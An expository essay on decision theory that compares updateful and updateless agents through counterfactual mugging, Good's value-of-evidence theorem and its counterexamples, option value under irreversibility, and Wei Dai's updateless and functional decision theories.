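# Should long-lived agents keep updating, or act on earlier commitments?

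## What it means for an agent to stop updating

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. An agent is anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on them. One long-running question is whether an agent should always act on its latest beliefs, or sometimes keep to a plan that it made, or would have made, when it knew less. The question is hardest for an agent late in a long life, when it has spent most of its resources and made commitments it cannot reverse, but is still learning.

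Suppose such an agent once made a pact with a distant neighbour. Neither knew whose land would fail, and each promised to send the other grain if its own harvests held and the other's failed. A shipment would help the receiver far more than it would hurt the sender, so both had good reason to sign. Ages later, the agent learns that its own land will never fail. It cares only about its own stores, nobody can punish it, and whether to send the next shipment is the last important decision it will face. Given what it now knows, sending the grain would only reduce its stores, but before it learned this, it had good reason to adopt a plan that requires sending it.

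An agent's prior is the probabilities it assigned before it received the evidence in question, in this case the news about its land. An agent updates when it replaces its prior with probabilities conditional on the new evidence and chooses by those. The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so it changes when the probabilities change. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation or history the agent might face, such as "send grain if my harvests hold, accept it if they fail." An agent's horizon is the stretch of future that its choices can still affect in ways it cares about, which may be very short even if the agent has a long time left to live.

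An updateful agent does the act with the highest expected value under its current probabilities. An updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, then does what that policy prescribes for its current situation. Philosophers call the earlier standpoint *ex ante*. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe taking this standpoint as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time.

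Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory are both updateful in their usual forms. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, it picks the act that would be the best news, the one it would most like to learn it had chosen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses similar slogans.

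Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. The problem involves a predictor, which is an agent or process whose behaviour depends on a forecast of what the chooser would do. The predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box, and has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if it forecast that the chooser would take the opaque box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and taking the transparent box adds $1,000 whether or not the opaque box is full. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because people who do that can expect to find it full.

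### Counterfactual mugging

The two theories agree again in the case that best isolates the effect of updating. A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor explains the setup and asks for the $100.

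| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value by the prior | Value once the agent has seen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 | −$100 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $450 is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000, which weights each branch by one half. The figure in the last column uses the same payoffs but gives heads a weight of one. The agent has the same goals in both columns but different probabilities.

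The case goes back to Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which swaps heads and tails and offers a prize of $10,000, so paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Nesov also specifies that the agent will never meet the predictor again. If the predictor kept coming back, even an updateful agent would have a reason to pay, because it could win later prizes.

According to the LessWrong Wiki entry *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay on heads. Paying has no good effects, and it isn't evidence of anything good either, since the agent has already seen the coin land and knows that the $1,000 is not coming. Yet both would sign a binding contract to pay if they were offered one before the toss. Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes this as versions of the same agent at different times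 working against each other. The agent cares about what happens in both branches before the toss, but only about one of them afterward.

The strength of the *ex ante* case for paying depends on the agent's prior and on the quality of the forecast. If the agent had thought heads more likely than 10 in 11, paying would have been a losing policy from the start. The forecast only has to be somewhat better than chance. With these sums, and a forecast equally reliable whichever policy the agent has, paying comes out ahead if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and a larger prize moves that threshold closer to 50 per cent.

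Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates problems in which reasoning from the earlier standpoint benefits the agent making the choice from problems like this one, in which the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. If the coin lands heads, the agent that pays permanently loses $100. Paying is the better choice only as judged by the prior, and someone with a different prior can disagree without making an arithmetic mistake. Much of the resistance to paying comes from this, and I think any defence of updateless choice has to address it directly.

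An agent can have reason to pay without being updateless. Suppose that on tails the predictor makes its prediction by simulating the agent seeing the coin land heads. An agent that sees heads might then be the simulation. If it thinks this is as likely as not, and cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of $450 by its current probabilities. Cooper and colleagues discuss the same argument for Newcomb's problem, where even odds of being the simulation make taking one box worth $499,500 more than taking both. The mugging therefore tests updating only if the agent is sure it is the real one. The farmer with the pact is in much the same position, since it has a real field in front of it.

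The same structure can arise without a being that tosses coins and reads minds. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they regard as equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. If the card is low, showing it seems harmless or even helpful. But if she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high. So she has to hide a low card to protect the secret she would have had if she had drawn a high one, and she gets nothing for it. People do something similar when they decline to answer an innocent question so that declining won't give anything away on other occasions, although most of them can expect those occasions to arrive.

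### Three things that pass for not updating

"An agent that does not update" could mean an agent that refuses to learn, one that learns but doesn't let what it learns affect its choices, or one that judges policies by a fixed prior. Some of the disagreement in this literature comes from confusing these three, because the phrase suggests an agent that ignores evidence.

Refusing to learn means avoiding evidence. Soto gives a version of the mugging that replaces the coin with whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. An agent that expects to play this game, and knows that it will act on whatever it believes at the time, has a reason not to work out the digit. The same holds for the coin. If the agent could agree to the deal while the coin was still covered, it would face an ordinary bet worth $450 and would take it. If the coin is uncovered first, an updateful agent will refuse on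 heads, and because it is known to refuse, it will collect nothing on tails. An updateful agent should therefore be willing to pay up to $450 to keep the coin covered.

An agent may also learn freely but not let what it learns affect some of its choices. For example, two drivers are heading towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, and one has resolved to drive straight on whatever the other does. That driver can watch the other car and correctly believe that a crash is coming, but it still won't swerve. The resolve may help the driver if the other one knows about it, but it also means driving straight on in cases where the driver should have swerved.

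An updateless agent judges policies by a fixed prior, but the prior is fixed only for that purpose. The agent still takes in every observation, and its policy may respond to all of them. If a prize is behind one of two doors and a reliable sign will show which, the best policy by the prior is to open the door the sign points to, so an updateless agent does what an updateful one would. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) say in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent that selects policies can always act as though it were conditioning on its observations, but an agent that conditions on them cannot always act as though it had selected a policy.

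In the mugging, an updateless agent that has seen heads still believes that the coin landed heads. If offered a side bet on the result at any odds that leave a profit, it will bet on heads, because "bet on the face you can see" is a winning policy under the prior too. It has the same beliefs about the coin as anyone else, but it hands over the $100 because it ranks its policies using its prior probabilities.

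Soto points out that there is a range of theories between complete updatelessness and complete updatefulness, on which an agent updates on some kinds of information and not on others. *Embedded Agency* observes that following an earlier self's policy makes sense only if that self can foresee all the situations that might arise, which is a demanding requirement for an agent at the start of a very long life.

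The confusion between these senses led to an exchange under Soto's post, which asked whether highly capable AI systems would bargain well with one another if they were updateless. The post described an updateless agent as scared to learn more because an opponent might exploit its reactions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the related theory called functional decision theory, replied that he did not recognise this description. A rational agent, he wrote, should never need to avoid information unless another agent is set on punishing it specifically for having learned something. On his account, being updateless is what keeps information from doing harm. An updateless agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted it to in that situation, so it has no motive to stay ignorant.

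Soto conceded that he had perhaps been unfair in portraying the updateless agent as afraid of information, but said his argument did not depend on that caricature. The agent has to decide whether and how its later actions should depend on a given piece of information. That dependence lets it respond better in some situations but exposes it to exploitation in others. No rule can determine which consideration matters more for every set of beliefs, so agents with different priors will decide differently, and each must decide before learning what would help it do so.

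Yudkowsky seems to me to be right about what "updateless" means, and Soto conceded this. But Soto still has a practical worry, that an agent can look at everything and still do badly if the prior that fixed its responses was poor. They still disagree about how often that would happen to very capable agents, and the definition of updateless choice cannot settle that question.

### Three ways of being bound

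"Commitment" has almost as many meanings as "not updating". A precommitment is an earlier step that removes, penalises or settles a later choice, and which of these it does matters a good deal.

Some agents cannot go back on an earlier commitment. If the agent in the mugging had handed $100 to an escrow agent before the toss, with irrevocable instructions to release it on heads, then on heads the money would go. Whether or not the agent regretted the arrangement, there would be no decision for a theory of choice to address. A penalty can have nearly the same effect. Nesov imagines a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it refuses the predictor. The agent could still refuse, but even an updateful agent would pay, because $100 is less than $1,000. If the forfeit were only $60, refusing would be cheaper, and the agent would have to decide whether its earlier intention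 gives it any reason to pay beyond avoiding the forfeit.

That agent made a plan and can break it. So can the farmer, and so can an agent that resolved before the toss to pay on heads, told nobody, and still has the money. Each made a decision for reasons it can still give, and the question is whether that decision has any authority over an agent that now knows more.

The agent Nesov describes made no plan but would have wanted one. It first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to sign a contract or even form an intention. MacDermott and colleagues discuss a similar agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor, which is right 99 per cent of the time, fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. An agent that would take both boxes can expect about $11,000,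 while one that would leave the $1,000 can expect $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent that never committed itself can recognise that it would have liked to, act accordingly, and get the same results as one that had the chance to commit.

That is correct as a statement about averages, but an agent that has already seen heads would lose $100 and gain nothing by acting as if it had committed itself. It can fairly object that it never agreed to anything, and that anyone who wants it to act as though it had must justify the demand.

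Which arguments apply to an agent depends on whether it broke a plan or never made one. Reasons based on keeping one's word, or on the value of being able to carry out one's own resolutions, apply to an agent that made a plan. They don't obviously apply to one that didn't. An argument from expected value under the prior applies to both, but if the agent never made a plan, someone has to specify which earlier standpoint counts, because the agent never considered the matter earlier.

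An agent late in a long life will often be in all of these positions at once. The farmer cannot recall the grain it has already shipped, whatever it learns later. It can still keep or break its pact over the shipment in the barn. If it meets another neighbour with whom it would have made a pact had it known in time, it has to decide whether that should affect what it does now. The debate over updateless choice is about these last two cases.

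## What new evidence is worth as choices run out

If an agent can gather more evidence without giving anything up, it should do so before it chooses. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked what justifies this. A racehorse may have one probability of winning given its jockey, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. If both are correct relative to their evidence, why should the bettor prefer the one based on more evidence?

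In a three-page note in 1967, I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that will update on it and then choose. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of this result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Ramsey (1990) gives a similar, earlier proof in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he did not publish in his lifetime.

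### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must pick one act from a list, and its payoff depends on the act and on the state of the world. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of act a in state s, and P(s) for the agent's probability that s is the actual state. If the agent chooses now, the most it can expect is

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s)

It could instead look first at something with several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. Write P(e) for the probability of result e, and P(s | e) for the probability of state s given that result. After seeing e, the agent will pick the best act by its new probabilities, so before looking it can expect

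Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) u(a, s)

To compare the two, let a* be the act that is best before looking. P(s) is the average of the P(s | e), weighted by the P(e), so the value of choosing now splits into one piece for each result:

Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) u(a*, s)

An agent that looks first can still choose a* whatever it sees, and will switch only to an act with a higher expected value under its new probabilities. So each piece, and therefore the total, is at least as large when the agent looks first. The totals are equal only if a* is still a best act after every possible result.

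*Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) compares this to a government that wants the highest possible national income. If the government can choose the best tax regime for each state separately, it will do at least as well as under any single national regime, because it could always choose the same regime everywhere. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making the agent certain of anything, such as a glimpse of cloth by candlelight.

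The proof needs several assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- The agent will update on what it sees and then choose the act with the highest expected value, and it knows this beforehand.
- The possible results do not overlap, and the agent learns exactly which one occurred.
- Looking changes neither the state of the world nor the payoff of any act in any state.
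- Nobody else's behaviour depends on whether the agent looks, or on what it would do after seeing a particular result.
- The agent ranks gambles by expected value and by nothing else.

When all these assumptions hold, an updateful agent and an updateless agent with the same prior agree on what to do. A policy's expected value under the prior is a sum with one term for each result. Each term depends only on the act assigned to that result, so an agent that picks the best act after each result also carries out the best policy. The two agents can choose differently only where an assumption fails, as the last one, about looking and forecasts, does in counterfactual mugging.

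### A commitment with and without an exit

Suppose an agent can use its remaining stores to settle a distant valley. It gains 100 if the soil is good and loses 80 if the soil is bad. It thinks the two are equally likely, so settling has an expected value of 10, compared with 0 for staying out. A free survey would reveal whether the soil is good. If the agent reads the survey first, it will settle only if the soil is good, which raises the expected value to 50.

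The survey is worth less to an agent that has already settled. Suppose the agent can still abandon the settlement, but doing so leaves it with a total payoff of −30. If the survey shows bad soil, it will leave and lose 30 instead of 80. That saves 50 half the time, so the survey is worth 25. If the agent cannot leave, the survey is worth nothing to it.

| Agent's position | Expected value without the survey | Expected value with the survey | Worth of the survey |
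|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet settled | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Settled, can leave at −30 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Settled, cannot leave | 10 | 10 | 0 |

As the outcome of leaving gets worse, evidence also has to be stronger to change the agent's decision. Suppose the survey can be wrong, and is equally reliable on good soil and bad. An agent that hasn't settled should act on a bad report if the survey is right more than 56 per cent of the time. Below that, settling is still better even after a bad report, so the survey is worth nothing. If the agent has settled and leaving would put it at −30, it should ignore a bad report unless the survey is right more than 72 per cent of the time. If leaving would put it at −79, the threshold rises above 99 per cent, and even a perfect survey is worth only half a unit.

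An agent that cannot leave the valley has no choices left to make about it, so updating cannot improve what it does. The survey is still as good a guide to the soil as it was before the agent settled, so updating on it isn't a mistake. An agent that refused to believe the survey would be wrong about the soil and gain nothing. Updating's zero value for action doesn't count in favour of earlier plans either, because every theory of choice prescribes the same act when only one is left.

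An agent will also rarely be certain that its actions can't matter. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that it could still leave the valley at −30, the survey is worth 0.25 to it. That is very little, but the agent loses nothing by reading the survey.

When the only choice left is whether to keep or break a commitment, evidence can matter a great deal. The farmer with the grain pact faces this choice. By Good's measure, the news about its land is worth having, because the farmer can avoid a loss by breaking the pact. But the measure is sound here only if the neighbour's conduct never depended on a prediction of what the farmer would do with such news.

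### The value of waiting

An agent that hasn't yet settled can wait for the survey, and economists have studied this choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined decisions such as whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth if left alone. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They found that an agent that compares only the expected costs and benefits of developing now will develop too readily, because this comparison omits the value of keeping both options open while the agent learns. Economists call this quasi-option value, and OECD guidance describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. It arises only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

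Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a two-period model to compare acting now with waiting. An agent that acts in the first period cannot undo the action in the second, but an agent that waits can still act then, knowing more. Traeger divides the benefit of waiting into the simple option value, which is the value of being able to act later even without learning anything, and the quasi-option value, which is the value that learning adds. The agent should act now only if the expected net value of acting now, compared with never acting, is greater than the sum of these two values.

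In the valley, settling now is worth 10. If delay lost nothing, waiting would also be worth 10 without a survey, and 50 with one. The agent should therefore wait unless delay loses more than the 40 that the survey adds. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states much the same rule for firms, which should invest only when postponing a project costs more than they can expect to gain from the information that arrives in the meantime.

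Being able to leave makes early commitment safer. If the agent can leave the valley at a loss of 30, and the survey will arrive whether or not the agent has settled, then settling now is worth 35. Waiting is worth 50 minus the loss from delay, so the agent should settle now if that loss is more than 15.

Waiting can be better than acting now even when acting now is worthwhile. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0 at even odds, so acting now is worth 1 on average. If the agent waits, it learns the payoff first and pays the cost only if the payoff is 4, which is worth 1.5 on average before discounting for the delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as the agent values a payoff in the second period at more than two-thirds of the same payoff in the first.

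In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized a related idea from finance, which treats a chance to invest like a financial option, a right to buy without an obligation to. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, had already pointed out that most investments are largely irreversible but can be postponed. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is how much more an agent gains from being able to postpone and learn than from the better of acting now and never acting. For the valley with free delay, it is 50 − 10 = 40, the same as the quasi-option value. The two values differ in Traeger's example, where the quasi-option value is half the discount factor and the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero when the discount factor is two-thirds or less. Traeger shows that both lead to the same decision if the agent applies them correctly.

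The preference for flexibility is clearest when an agent must act fully or not at all. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when the agent can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails for agents that are very unwilling to accept less in one period to get more in another. Waiting can also close off options. The OECD notes that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. A fishing fleet is hard to convert to other uses, but the fish stock may not recover while the fleet's owners wait for better data. In such cases, the prospect of learning more favours whichever act keeps more options open.

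### How a longer horizon changes the sums

Suppose the valley yields 10 a year on good soil and loses 8 a year on bad soil, and the survey takes one year to arrive. Over ten years, these add up to the 100 and −80 in the original example. If the agent has T years left, settling now with no option to leave has an expected value of T. Waiting has an expected value of 5 × (T − 1), because half the time the agent will settle on good soil a year late.

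With ten years left, the expected gain is 10 from settling now and 45 from waiting a year for the soil survey. With a hundred years left, the expected gains are 100 and 495, and an agent that settles on bad soil will lose 800 instead of 80. Waiting a year gives up an expected gain of 5 in both cases, but knowing the soil is worth more the longer the settlement will last. An agent with a hundred years left should wait for any survey that takes less than eighty years to arrive. An agent with one year left should settle at once, for an expected gain of 1, because it would have no time to use what it learned.

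A long horizon therefore makes waiting more valuable and a bad irreversible step more harmful, and both effects matter for early agreements about the far future. These effects are weaker if the agent cares less about later years, because it then acts much as if its horizon were shorter. Waiting is also less valuable if the opportunity may disappear. Even so, an agent with ten years left should wait the year unless it thinks there is more than a 78 per cent chance that somebody else will take the valley in that time.

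Age can thus lower the value of evidence even if the agent has made no commitments. If an agent has just arrived in the valley but has only a year to live, next year's survey is of as little use to it as to an agent that settled there long ago and cannot leave.

### When an agent can decline free evidence

There are cases in which an agent would rather not look, even though looking is free. Each of them breaks one of Good's assumptions.

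Learning something can change the value of an act. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adapts a case from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele in which a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense and could first read a summary that names the villain. The reader should skip the summary, because it would spoil the novel, and the reader would then pick the biography and enjoy it less than the unspoiled novel.

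Looking can also lower an agent's expected payoff when a predictor has already forecast whether it will look. Schwarz describes an agent that must take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If the predictor forecast that it wouldn't, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. The agent thinks the two forecasts equally likely. A causal decision theorist that doesn't look will take the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor forecast this and take the black box, which by its present probabilities is worth only 50 cents. The weather doesn't affect what is in the boxes, but by looking the agent also learns that it is an agent that looks. Schwarz traces the problem to a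 hidden requirement, violated here, that the probability of what the agent might learn doesn't depend on its choices.

An evidential decision theorist has a similar reason not to look inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, if the predictor took the offer to look into account. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so the predictor would have left the opaque box empty. An agent that expects to decline the offer and take only the opaque box is nearly certain that the box is full. If it uses that probability in Good's formula, it will calculate an expected payoff of about $1,001,000 from looking, but an agent that looks should expect about $1,000.

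The same problem arises in counterfactual mugging, so an updateful agent would pay to keep the coin covered. Good's formula puts the value of looking before accepting the deal at $500 because it assumes that the agent will refuse on heads at no cost and still collect $1,000 on tails, but no agent can do both. Learning about a rival's plans can similarly harm an agent if the rival foresees that the agent will give way.

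In another case from Schwarz, nobody predicts whether the agent will look at the evidence. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. A bystander, unknown to the psychologist, offers the agent a note naming the box with the dollar, and the agent is 90 per cent confident that the note is right. The agent can count on $1 if it ignores the note, but can expect only 90 cents if it reads it. Good's formula values an uninformed choice at the expected value of the best available act, which can be too low here. A causal decision theorist that hasn't made up its mind may value each box at less than $1, even though choosing between them without the note is worth $1.

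Schwarz concludes that the theorem is false as usually stated, and that the formula for looking first is a hand-wavy shortcut that doesn't follow from the decision theory Good was using. Ahmed and Salow consider the proof valid but its premises open to dispute. On both views, the theorem still holds for a question like the soil in the valley, where nobody forecasts the agent's choice and reading the survey doesn't change the harvest.

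Ahmed and Salow's own first case uses a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and it involves no predictor. An agent that glances at the clock can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those three are even. So whenever the position is odd, a glance makes the agent more confident that it is even, and vice versa. The agent can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the position is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. It would buy neither without looking, but if it looks, it will always buy the losing bet.

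Here the possible results overlap, because what the agent learns when the hand is at 53 is compatible with the hand being at 52, where it would have learned something different. An agent that could always tell what its evidence is could work out the position, but Ahmed and Salow reply that it is far from obvious that inexact perception allows this, and that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on it. The case also requires the agent to spread its confidence fairly evenly over the three positions. If it gave the middle one 80 per cent, looking would help. They calculate that the problem arises whenever each neighbouring position gets more than 25 per cent and the bets are suitably priced.

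The clock is a rare example of an earlier plan doing better than updating when nobody is making forecasts. Before looking, the agent would prefer to make the opposite of the bets it will favor after looking, because those would win 40 cents every time. Evidence probably doesn't often mislead in such a regular way, and an agent that knew it would could decline to look.

Ahmed and Salow's other case concerns agents that don't rank gambles by expected value. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on numbers 2 to 11 to one that pays $1 million on numbers 1 to 11. Many of them switch if both gambles also pay $1 million on every number from 12 to 100, because the second then guarantees $1 million. This pattern, the Allais paradox, violates the independence axiom, the principle that a payoff common to two gambles shouldn't affect which is better. Suppose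 these people could first find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, both gambles pay the same. If it isn't, the two decisions become identical, and in at least one of them they will be willing to take the option they now reject, so they would rather not find out before making that decision.

Defenders of the axiom reply that such people would pay to avoid free information, and so could be exploited. Ahmed and Salow take no side, but they list several answers, including that few real bookmakers could exploit people this way. For an agent that does maximise expected value, the case gives no reason to avoid evidence.

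An agent may also doubt its own future reasoning. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos showing that free information can harm an agent that forgets things, takes signals at face value or believes what it wants to be true. An agent that expects its judgement to decline over a very long life could have reason to limit what its later self learns, or how that self can act on what it learns.

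Ahmed and Salow propose replacing Good's theorem with a weaker principle called Conditionality, which says that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can freely do so. The agent can do this without learning the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place one bet if a coin is made of copper and another if it isn't. Having this power can't make the agent worse off by its current judgment, because it can always tell the computer to place the same bet either way. A set of instructions for the computer is a policy for that question.

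## How an updateless agent chooses

The computer's instructions cover the possible answers to one question. An updateless agent's policy covers everything the agent could ever observe. In principle, the agent finds the right act in four steps:

1. It lists every history it could face. A history is everything the agent has observed up to the moment of a choice.
2. It lists every possible policy for those histories.
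3. It scores each policy by its expected value under the prior.
4. It finds the history it is actually in and performs the act that the best policy assigns to that history.

The agent uses what it has learned only in the last step. *UDT1.01* (2024), a post on making updateless choice computable, describes observations as a way for an agent to locate itself among the possibilities, not as a reason to discard the others.

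Suppose that exactly one of the two harvests in the grain pact will fail, with even odds on which. A shipment lowers the sender's payoff by 10 and raises the receiver's by 50. The neighbour forecasts the farmer's conduct perfectly, and will send grain only if the farmer would have sent it had the neighbour's harvest failed instead. The farmer could face two histories. If its harvest holds, it can ship grain or keep it, and if its harvest fails, it can accept whatever arrives or decline it.

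| Policy | If the farmer's land holds | If the farmer's land fails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, accept | −10 | 50 | 20 |
| Ship, decline | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Keep, accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep, decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The farmer's land has held. An updateless farmer takes the action that the best policy assigns to that history, which is to ship the grain. An updateful farmer compares −10 for shipping with 0 for keeping the grain, and keeps it.

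### The formal definition

*SUDT*, a simplified model of updateless choice, needs only a few ingredients. In notation close to that model's, the agent finds

π* = argmax_π Σ_w P(w) u(o(w, π))

and then, in history h, performs the act π*(h).

- w is a possible world, which settles everything that isn't up to the agent, such as whose land fails.
- P(w) is the prior probability of that world.
- π is a policy, and π(h) is the act it assigns to history h.
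- o(w, π) is the outcome if w is the actual world and the agent has policy π.
- u is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.
- Σ_w adds up the results for all the worlds, and argmax_π picks out the policy with the largest total.

The outcome depends on the whole policy, including acts assigned to histories that never arise in that world, which is how the model represents a predictor. The formula has no term for what the agent has observed, so observations affect only which part of π* the agent carries out.

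*SUDT* gives an example that makes this hard to accept. A predictor tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. The agent must say "heads" or "tails". Saying "heads" leads to a very good future, and saying "tails" leads to human extinction. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have forecast what the agent would say on heads, then caused extinction if the forecast was "heads" and the very good future if it was "tails". A policy of saying "tails" leads to the good future with probability 0.999, so an updateless agent says "tails" even though it can see that this will wipe out humanity.

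### From single acts to whole policies

Wei Dai gave the first version of this theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is a program that runs S, possibly in more than one place. It might run S once where the agent acts, and again where a predictor works out what the agent would do. Returning Y on input X therefore determines what happens in all of these places.

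The agent may be unsure which program describes its world, so it cares about a whole list of them. It also can't work out every consequence of an output, so Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities for how the programs would run. How such a subroutine would work was an open problem, as Dai acknowledged. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of output Y on input X as

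EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

Here E is one complete account of how all the programs run. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be true if the algorithm returned Y on input X, and U(E) is the utility if E is true. The agent returns the output with the highest score.

Dai points out that this procedure never updates explicitly. Some programs never give S the input X and don't otherwise depend on its output. They run the same way whatever the agent returns, so the agent can leave them out of the comparison without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

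This version, now known as UDT 1.0, evaluates one act at a time. Dai had assumed that choosing the best act for each input would produce the best overall policy, but then found an apparent counterexample, which he restates in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose option A or option B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

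An obvious solution is to choose A on seeing 1 and B on seeing 2. But a UDT 1.0 agent that sees 1 considers only its output for that input. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose A or B, each option has an expected value of $5, and it has no reason to prefer either. If both copies break the tie by choosing A, they get nothing. They would succeed if each had the right belief about the other, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

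In February 2010, Dai proposed UDT 1.1, which scores whole mappings from inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the score of a mapping f is

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E)

The input X no longer appears, so the agent can find the best mapping before it observes anything, then look up its output when an input arrives. The mapping "A on 1, B on 2" earns $10 for each copy, while "A on both" earns nothing. The opposite assignment also earns $10, so the copies must break ties between mappings in the same way. They do, because they run the same algorithm.

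An agent that chooses each act separately can also get stuck with a poor combination of acts. Suppose instead that each copy gets $100 if both choose A, $200 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to choose A, then A is the best choice for each, and they get $100 each instead of $200. *UDT1.01* compares an agent's possible selves to players in a game who all want the same thing. Each player's choice can be the best response to the others' even though the group could do better. In a long-lived agent, the players would include the agent at different dates and in different possible lives, and UDT 1.1 chooses for all of them together.

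### Functional decision theory and the choice of counterfactuals

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, is closely related. MacDermott and colleagues summarize it as choosing how you would like every instance of your decision function to behave. They treat it as causal decision theory with two changes: the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act, without conditioning on its observations, and it counts the rule's logical consequences as effects.

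The changes answer separate questions. One is whether the agent should judge its options by its prior or by its present probabilities. The other is about counterfactuals, meaning what the agent should suppose would be different if it chose differently. MacDermott and colleagues write the quantities that the three theories maximise as follows:

- Causal decision theory: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = obs]
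- Evidential decision theory: E[U | D = d, Obs = obs]
- Functional decision theory: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

E[U | …] is expected utility given what follows the bar. D is the decision, d is a particular act, and Obs = obs is what the agent has observed. D̃ is the agent's decision rule, and d̃ is a particular rule. A "do" before a variable means setting it from outside, which changes its effects but gives no information about its causes. Without the "do", the act is also evidence about its causes.

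To compare the theories, MacDermott and colleagues draw the problems as mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable, such as the prediction or the decision, and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for the mechanism behind each variable, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction, so changing the rule changes the prediction as well as the act, while changing only the act does not affect the prediction.

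Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes isolates the effect of updating. Once the agent has seen the money, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, so causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes. An agent following functional decision theory doesn't condition on what it sees, so it takes one. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent following causal decision theory would also take one box if the theory were made updateless. One-boxing in this case therefore doesn't require a logical notion of causation.

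A prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs the same code isolates the choice of counterfactuals, because the agent has nothing to update on beyond the setup. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If changing the agent's rule means changing only what its own machine does, the twin's behaviour stays fixed and the agent defects. If it means changing what the shared code produces wherever it runs, the twin's behaviour changes too and the agent cooperates.

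| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, updateful | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Evidential, updateful | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

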